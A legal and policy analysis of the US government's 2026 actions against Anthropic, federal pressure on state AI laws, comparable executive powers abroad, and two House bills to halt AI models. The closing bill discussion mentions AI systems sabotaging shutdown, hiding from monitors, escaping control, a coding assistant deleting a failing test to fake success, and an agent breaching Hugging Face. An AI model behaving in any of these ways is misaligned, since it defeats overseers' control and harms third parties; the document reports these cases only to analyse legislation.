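To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that the government had not shown this. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the label after the dispute had become public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement, and both attacked the company's ideology. On March 4, with the designations already signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were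 "very close" to a contract.

The government had asked for the looser test that applies when it acts as an employer or customer, since a customer may end a relationship for reasons that would not justify a fine. Lin held that this test did not apply, because ordering other companies to shun Anthropic goes far beyond a customer's decision. She would have ruled for Anthropic even under the looser test.

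Anthropic claimed that the department denied it due process by designating it without asking for its response. The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond if it applies a label that both damages the company's reputation and removes a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. It then gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. By late March, Michael had dropped his warning about a shutdown during an operation and was arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin thought an earlier exchange might have prevented the mistake.

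Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert attacks, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also told Congress nothing about the less intrusive measures he had considered. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had provided it instead. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

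Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to tell every agency to stop using the company's products. This claim was the closest to the question in the steel seizure case. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. She also followed a 1994 Supreme Court decision that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. She still ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's order, because they had taken part in the retaliation. A President therefore has a good deal of power over what his own departments buy, but he may not use it to punish speech.

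Lin's ruling did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic filed its second case, also on March 9, in the D.C. Circuit because challenges under section 4713 go directly there. On April 8, the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

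On September 25 the judges upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic wanted the judges to require a bad motive, because the definition also mentions sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

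Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Henderson's reading seems better. When the Supreme Court struck down the eviction ban, it read a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. Every software company decides what its product will not do. If that is manipulation, the Secretary could use a law against sabotage on almost any supplier whose product has limits he dislikes. Katsas's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after using "an adversary" in 2010. That change widens the group of people who might pose a risk, but it does not obviously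 widen the kinds of conduct that count.

The two courts also described Claude differently. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and forbid others by contract. But the department's fear that Claude might refuse an order is much more reasonable if the restrictions are in the model.

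The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is easy to accept for the statutory claims, since the statutes' definitions differ, but harder for the constitutional ones, because the majority rejected Anthropic's arguments about retaliation and lack of process in a case arising from the same events. The majority treated the procedural failures as harmless because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That is probably true, but this reasoning benefits officials who decide before hearing from the affected party.

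On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

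Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies can still buy it, and defense contractors can still use it for other work.

### The government's case

The government has a strong legal basis for choosing its own suppliers. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that the United States, like a private buyer, may decide whom to buy from and set its terms of purchase. Congress has since added rules on competition and on excluding contractors, but none of them requires the Defense Department to accept a usage policy it dislikes. Lin agreed that the department may pick any AI supplier it wants.

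The policy argument for "all lawful uses" also has force. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike generals, Anthropic does not answer to elected officials. No commander would want to depend on a phone call to the company, but Michael said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

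All of this justifies buying a different model, but it does not explain why the department also needed to brand Anthropic a security risk. The government answered that ending its own contracts would leave Claude inside products it buys from other companies. Lin pointed to a rule that already stops contractors from hiring excluded companies for subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the standard version of Claude, so the department's worry was more reasonable than Lin allowed. The department could have dealt with the problem through a contract term that kept Claude out of work on sensitive systems. That term would have been a condition on the product it was buying, the kind that survives most easily.

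The designation was also far more costly to Anthropic than a lost contract. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, compared with the $200 million at most that its agreement with the department was worth. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions. Although the government eventually lost one of the two cases, other AI companies could see that they might face similar losses if they refused.

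### The order against state AI laws

Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, used federal money as leverage against state AI laws. Congress had twice declined that year to override those laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on them from a budget bill. In its final form, the moratorium would have been a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband money. In December, congressional leaders left similar language out of the annual defense bill.

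The order gave federal agencies several jobs:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous and deny some broadband money to states that had them.
- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws.
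- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers.

An executive order cannot by itself override, or preempt, a state law. The Constitution makes federal "Laws" supreme over state law, and Congress makes those laws. A federal regulation can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Medellín*, holding that President Bush's memorandum could not make Texas set aside its own court rules. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the laws on airline deregulation and car emissions, in which Congress itself took power from the states.

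The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have the same difficulty. Congress gave the FCC power over telephone, broadcasting and similar services, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the FCC's view that an AI model is such a service. The FTC could tell companies in a policy statement how it interprets its statute, but the statement would not bind a state.

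### The litigation task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). At least 38 states had passed some kind of AI law by then. But a conflict with policy is not a legal claim, so the task force has to find something else wrong with each law. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that Bondi's memo listed three grounds:

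- **The law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.** States may not discriminate against businesses from other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were elsewhere. A state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike would probably survive too.
- **An existing federal regulation overrides it.** This could work against a particular clause that conflicts with, say, a banking rule. It cannot work against most duties on AI developers, because there is no federal regulation for them to conflict with.
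- **The law is illegal for some other reason.** This leaves room for free speech claims, which may be the most promising. A law that tells a developer what its model must say, or what warnings it must publish, could violate the First Amendment whatever Trump's policy is.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, says in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or to punish states for passing them. The claim about challenging laws goes too far, since the Justice Department regularly sues states over laws it considers unconstitutional. His claim about punishment is stronger, because only Congress can grant the power to withhold money.

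### Conditions on broadband money

Congress created the $42.5 billion broadband program in 2021 and divided most of the money among the states by formula. The administration later told states to choose cheaper ways of connecting homes, which left about half of the money unspent, and Trump's condition applies to the unspent money.

The Supreme Court set the main limits on grant conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), where it let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and it must relate to the purpose of the program. It must not require the state to violate the Constitution or amount to compulsion.

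Trump's condition is weak on clarity because states learned their shares of the broadband money in 2023, more than two years before anyone mentioned their AI laws. Its connection to the program is also thin. According to the order, a patchwork of state AI laws would hold back applications that need fast networks, but a rule on AI in hiring doesn't affect whether a farmhouse gets broadband. A claim that the condition compels states would be weaker. The Supreme Court found compulsion in 2012, when states that refused to expand Medicaid stood to lose more than a tenth of their budgets. California's entire share of the broadband program was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of what the state spends in a year.

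These rules limit what Congress itself may do, and a President also needs a statute that authorizes the condition. The Secretary of Health could require vaccination at hospitals because Congress had told him to set conditions for patients' safety. The broadband law lets Commerce approve how states spend the money on internet access, but it gives Commerce no express power to judge their AI laws. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized that condition. The case against the AI condition is stronger in one way, because the Senate had just voted down something very similar. Trump's lawyers can point out that his order tells Commerce to act only as far as federal law allows. That wording helps defend the order itself, but not a later decision to deny a state its money.

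Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending money to carry out the order. A state that lost funds would have an obvious injury and could sue Commerce under the APA, because there is no exemption here like the one for export controls.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case. The state had passed one of the broadest state AI laws, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make decisions about people. The law led to a court fight, and Colorado had repealed it by July 2026, when the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that still cited Colorado's as an example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but it is hard to say how much, because the law also had critics within the state. Other states with AI laws can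 now expect similar pressure, and if they also give way before Commerce denies them any money, no court will have a denial to review.

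## India, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands: other constitutions, similar gaps

Governments outside the United States have also tried to control technology companies without a statute that clearly covers the decision. In March 2024 India's IT ministry told internet platforms to get its permission before offering certain AI models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. The United Kingdom tests frontier models only by agreement with their developers. In 2025 the Netherlands used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to block decisions at a chipmaker.

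### The Indian advisory

Shortly before India's 2024 national election, a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links this answer to an advisory that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued on March 1.

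The ministry told platforms they needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer models that were unreliable or still under testing, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and ask users to accept a pop-up warning. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, developers might have had to demonstrate their products or stress-test them before getting permission.

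The ministry relied on rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act protects "intermediaries", companies that carry other people's content, from liability for that content if they take certain precautions against unlawful material. The ministry presented getting its permission as one of these precautions, although the rules did not mention permission to release a model. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out that the act does not define an untested or unreliable model. Developers keep testing their models after release, and no language model is fully reliable, so the ministry could have applied the advisory to nearly all of them.

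It was also unclear whether the developer of a chatbot is an intermediary, since the chatbot writes the answers itself. If the developer is not an intermediary, it never had the act's protection and could not lose it by ignoring the ministry.

IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, but companies still took this one seriously. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that no longer required permission, and reportedly sent it to eight large companies.

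Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the withdrawal as evidence that the government can adapt quickly. That is fair, but the ministry could change course so easily because it had skipped the procedures for making a binding rule. A company that had delayed a product for those two weeks would have had little basis for a legal claim.

### What India's executive may do without a statute

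Article 73 of India's constitution extends the national government's executive power to every subject on which Parliament may make laws, even if Parliament has not passed one. Article 162 gives the states a similar power.

The Supreme Court of India explained how far this power extends in *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955). Schools in Punjab had used textbooks from private publishers until the state government began publishing the books itself, taking the copyright from authors and paying them a 5 percent royalty. A family of publishers sued, arguing that the government could not enter their business without a statute.

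The court ruled unanimously against the publishers. Chief Justice B. K. Mukherjea described executive power as what remains of government after excluding lawmaking and judging cases. The state's legislature had approved the spending, and the publishers had no legal right to have schools choose their books. But he added that the government would need specific legislation to encroach on private rights.

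The Court enforced that limit in *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962). Police had watched a man's house and visited it at night under regulations that had no statutory basis. The government could restrict his constitutional freedoms only by "law", and the judges held that the police regulations were not law.

Under these cases, India's IT ministry may set up a testing laboratory, publish warnings about a model and decide which models the government buys. It could not rely on Article 73 to forbid a company from releasing a model, because the constitution requires a "law" to restrict trade or speech. If a platform had ignored the March 1 advisory, the ministry's best threat would have been to argue, in a later case over unlawful content, that the platform had lost its protection as an intermediary. That threat might have been enough to make a large platform comply, because large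 platforms carry so much content.

The ministry could have tried to turn the advisory into a binding rule, but the rule would still have had to stay within the 2000 act. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit identify false online reports about the government's business, partly because the act did not authorize the rule.

### What British ministers may do without an Act

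British ministers have some powers that Parliament never gave them. The oldest are prerogative powers, which once belonged to the monarch personally and which ministers now mostly exercise. They include making treaties, sending troops abroad and issuing passports.

Government lawyers also claim that ministers may do anything a private person may do, such as sign contracts, hire staff and publish reports, unless a statute prevents it. This view is often called the Ram doctrine, after Granville Ram, a government lawyer who set it out in a 1945 memorandum. Critics reply that the comparison with a private person is poor because ministers spend public money and must act in the public interest. In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee said the usual description of the doctrine was misleading and that people should stop using the term "Ram doctrine".

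Even on the government's view, the doctrine does not let a minister give orders to a company, because a private person cannot do that either. An order needs a statute or a prerogative power, and judges have limited the prerogative for more than four centuries:

- **The *Case of Proclamations* (1610).** King James I had issued proclamations against new buildings in London and against making starch from wheat. Chief Justice Edward Coke and his colleagues advised that the King could not create a new offense this way and had only the prerogatives that the law allowed him.
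- ***Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920).** During the First World War the army took over a London hotel and claimed a prerogative right to use it without paying compensation as a legal duty. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a statute already covered such seizures and provided for compensation. The government had to follow it.
- **The *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995).** Parliament had passed a compensation scheme for victims of crime and left the Home Secretary to choose its starting date. He decided never to start it and set up a cheaper scheme under the prerogative. The House of Lords ruled against him, three to two, although the statutory scheme was not yet in force.
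- ***Miller* (2017).** Ministers wanted to use their treaty power to begin leaving the European Union. The Supreme Court held, eight to three, that they needed an Act, because leaving would change domestic law and remove rights that people held under it.

Courts will not add new prerogatives. In 1964 Lord Justice Diplock said it was "350 years and a civil war too late" to broaden them. A minister who wanted to stop an AI model would therefore need an existing prerogative that covered doing so. The most promising might be the prerogative to keep the peace, which the Court of Appeal recognized in 1987 in a case about the Home Secretary supplying police forces with plastic bullets and tear gas. But giving equipment to the police is very different from ordering a company to withdraw a product.

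### If a developer refuses the AI Security Institute

UK ministers set up the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 without an Act of Parliament. They hardly needed one, since even a private company can hire researchers and sign testing agreements. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge.

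Working on this basis, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). But the institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will disclose incidents, or that it will act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does.

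This weakness showed in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the testing as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that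 ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If a developer refused access outright, the institute could wait for the release and test the model as an ordinary customer. Its findings would then come too late to delay the release, and it would probably see only the version with all its safeguards on. The institute could also tell the public that the developer had refused. Ministers could decline to buy the model for government use, subject to public purchasing rules.

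Regulators could use their statutory powers to address some risks. The data protection regulator can demand information about how a company uses personal data. In a May 2026 debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images. None of these powers would let officials inspect an unreleased model on the grounds that it might be good at hacking.

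The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets UK ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by cutting off electricity or health services. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A model that was already disrupting hospitals might qualify, but a developer's refusal to take part in a test almost certainly would not. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

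Regulations of that kind might also have limited effect on a developer with no staff or servers in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the most advanced models mostly come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Britain could try to block access for its own users, but it would struggle to compel a company in California to hand over an unreleased model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out legislation.

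### A 1952 goods law and a chipmaker

The Dutch government did have a statute to cite when it intervened at Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes fairly simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30, 2025, the minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had invoked the act since it came into force in 1952, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

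Karremans kept the order confidential until others revealed it on October 12. He then gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025). He said Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned. The order lasted up to a year and let Karremans block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival, but ordinary production could continue.

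The Dutch order let the state stop harmful decisions at Nexperia without taking control of the company. Karremans described the state as a supervisor with that power in a second letter from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, in November, and rejected the many reports that the Netherlands had taken control. Soon after the order, however, a court took control away from Wingtech in a separate case. On October 1 several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam, to investigate the company. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

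The order did not fit the 1952 act easily. Karremans invoked the act to keep goods available in an emergency, but Nexperia's chips were not yet scarce. He argued that Europe would soon lose the company's local factories and with them a secure supply. That is a reasonable use of a law meant to prepare for emergencies. But the order also froze intellectual property and changes in personnel, and it is harder to see why a law about goods should cover those. The newer Dutch law on screening foreign investment was little help because it took effect in 2023, after Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

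Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked Karremans whether the order was proportionate, what other measures he had considered, and whether he had expected China to treat it as a nationalization (Tweede Kamer, 2025). On October 4 China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company cuts and packages many of its chips. The order was meant to protect the supply of chips, but it had helped set off a shortage that forced some customers to stop production.

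Wingtech could object to the order and then go to court, but Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that the order would stay in force during a challenge. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after China began allowing exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

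The court case continued without the order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt whether Nexperia was run properly, ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the ruling did not concern the minister's order, so the ruling gives no guidance on whether he had applied the 1952 act too broadly.

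In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in August the court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that in November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

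### Powers the EU has to be given

The European Union's institutions have even less room to act than a Dutch minister. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU has only the powers its member states gave it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with those states. Article 13 applies a similar limit to each institution.

The Court of Justice enforced this in *France v. Commission* (1994). The European Commission, the EU's executive, had signed an agreement with the United States on enforcing competition law, but the treaty gave the power to conclude such agreements to the Council, where national ministers sit. The Commission relied partly on past practice, and the judges ruled that mere practice could not override the treaty. The American argument from acquiescence would therefore have helped the Commission very little.

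Christakis describes in *The Anthropic episode* how European politicians demanded more technological independence after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The European Commission could not have responded with its own emergency order unless a treaty or an EU law allowed it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and, in certain cases, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. National security remains the responsibility of each member state.

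### When the legislature is silent

If an Indian minister ordered a developer to hold back a model and no statute covered the order, the minister would lose in court because the order restricts a private right. A British minister would lose unless an old prerogative covered the order. Dutch courts also expect a statute to authorize serious intrusions. In 1973 the Dutch Supreme Court held that Amsterdam's water company could not add fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth without clear legal authority. The Commission would lose because nobody had given it the power to make such an order.

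An American agency would be in much the same position as the Commission, since it has only the powers that Congress delegates. Under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, however, the President may succeed when Congress has said nothing, and a long practice that Congress tolerates can strengthen his claim to a power. Presidents can still add to their powers this way, as they did with 80 years of orders on public land. British prerogative also rests on old practice, but judges do not accept new prerogative powers.

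Gaps in statute last longer in the United States, however, because the President often cannot get a bill through Congress. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so it can get new powers quickly. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks was preparing to close its blast furnaces. Ministers recalled Parliament for a Saturday sitting, and by that evening it had passed an Act letting them direct how the company used the steelworks, authority of a kind that Congress never gave Truman.

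## Bills that would assign the power to halt a model

Two bills that have been before the U.S. Congress since July 2026 would let a named official halt an AI model. Congress had passed neither by early December. The bills would give the power to different departments and let them use it at different times.

### The elements of an assigned power

A statute that assigns this power has to settle several matters that the June order against Anthropic left open:

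- **The official.** One person should answer for both the order and the technical analysis behind it.
- **The trigger.** The statute must say how dangerous a model has to be.
- **The standard of proof.** It must also say what evidence the official needs and whether he has to put it in writing.
- **The duration.** An order with no end date lasts until the official changes his mind or the company gives him what he wants.
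- **Notice to the company.** A developer with some warning may be able to fix the problem before the order takes effect.
- **Disclosure to the public.** Customers and competitors need to know what the official ordered and why.
- **Review by a court or Congress.** Review has to come soon enough to matter.

### Aircraft and drugs

Congress answered many of these questions long ago for aircraft and drugs. Section 46105(c) of Title 49 lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue an order immediately and without notice if the administrator believes an air safety emergency requires it. The administrator must then immediately begin a formal proceeding. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order on March 13, 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The statute sets no time limit on such orders, and this one lasted twenty months. Anyone with a substantial interest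 in an order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, and the judges must accept the FAA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

Section 44709 covers the certificates that pilots, airlines and manufacturers need. If the FAA suspends one in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must rule on that request within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

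Drug law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend a drug's approval immediately if he finds an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer gets prompt notice and a fast hearing only after the suspension. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this decision. In 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He allowed 90 days for doctors to move patients to other treatments, and a federal judge refused to block the suspension. A hazard can evidently be "imminent" even if the official thinks an overnight halt would do more harm than a gradual one.

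Neither the aviation statute nor the drug statute precisely defines the danger that justifies emergency action. Congress could leave the wording vague because both emergency powers supplement a licensing system. A company needs approval before it sells a new airliner or drug, so the agency already has test results and a standard to compare them with. An official who halts an AI model may have only what the developer chose to share in a voluntary review. A statute for AI therefore has to require testing in advance or define the danger more precisely.

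### The two bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) the same day.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
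|---|---|---|
| Official | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developed with over $100 million of computing, and offered to others by a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology the year before |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already occurred |
| Proof | Written finding with facts and reasons; the Secretary bears the burden at a hearing | A determination that the incident occurred |
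| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit |
| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | None required before the order |
| Disclosure | Congress within three days; the public sees final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress; the company tells users where practicable |
| Review | Agency hearing, then a federal trial court in Washington | Reconsideration by the Secretary; D.C. Circuit |
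| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

### A risk that is present

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

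The word "imminent" adds little restriction beyond these numbers, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present long before any harm is near, so the Secretary could act against a model that might help someone cause a disaster years from now.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary could then issue a final order after making the full written finding, and could renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary could also restrict a single feature or group of users and leave the rest of the model running.

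The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a possible source of evidence for using the emergency power. The largest developers would have to hire private auditors licensed by Commerce, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. These audits would partly make up for the lack of a licensing system. But the requirement would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, while the emergency power would cover every developer of a frontier model.

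The weakest part of the bill is court review. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The June order lasted eighteen days, so a provisional order of the same length would also have escaped review. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine it. He could not issue another on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but 45 days is a long time to keep a commercial product off the market.

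Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models, such as China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. That defense might also have failed under this bill. The bill excludes information that the public can get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's chatbot does not count as such a source. Anthropic could answer that, under a separate requirement, the bill covers weapons help only if it is "not publicly available", and that anyone could get this help from Kimi.

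The FRONTIER Act would also take power away from the President. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A President who ignored the section and relied on the Constitution would fall into Justice Jackson's third category, where a President acts against the will of Congress. But Commerce could still restrict a model by sending another export letter citing diversion to foreign military intelligence rather than a catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

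### Waiting for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after a "covered incident". An incident is covered if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escaped control, or did something unintended that killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million.

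The bill would not have authorized the June order, because officials were worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody said the model had already done any of these things. The bill also would not let officials stop a dangerous release, because they would have to wait for an incident before acting.

The trigger is very broad in one respect, because loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work might qualify, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

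The bill might also not cover the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could argue that an attack on an outside company was no longer part of the test, but the bill should say so explicitly.

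Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and he would have five days to answer. Aviation law sets the same deadlines for an emergency suspension of a certificate, but there a separate board decides whether the emergency is real. Under the bill, the company would appeal to the official who issued the order, and the appeal would fail if he did not answer. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That is better than six weeks with no access to a court, but the order could continue indefinitely if the judges upheld it.

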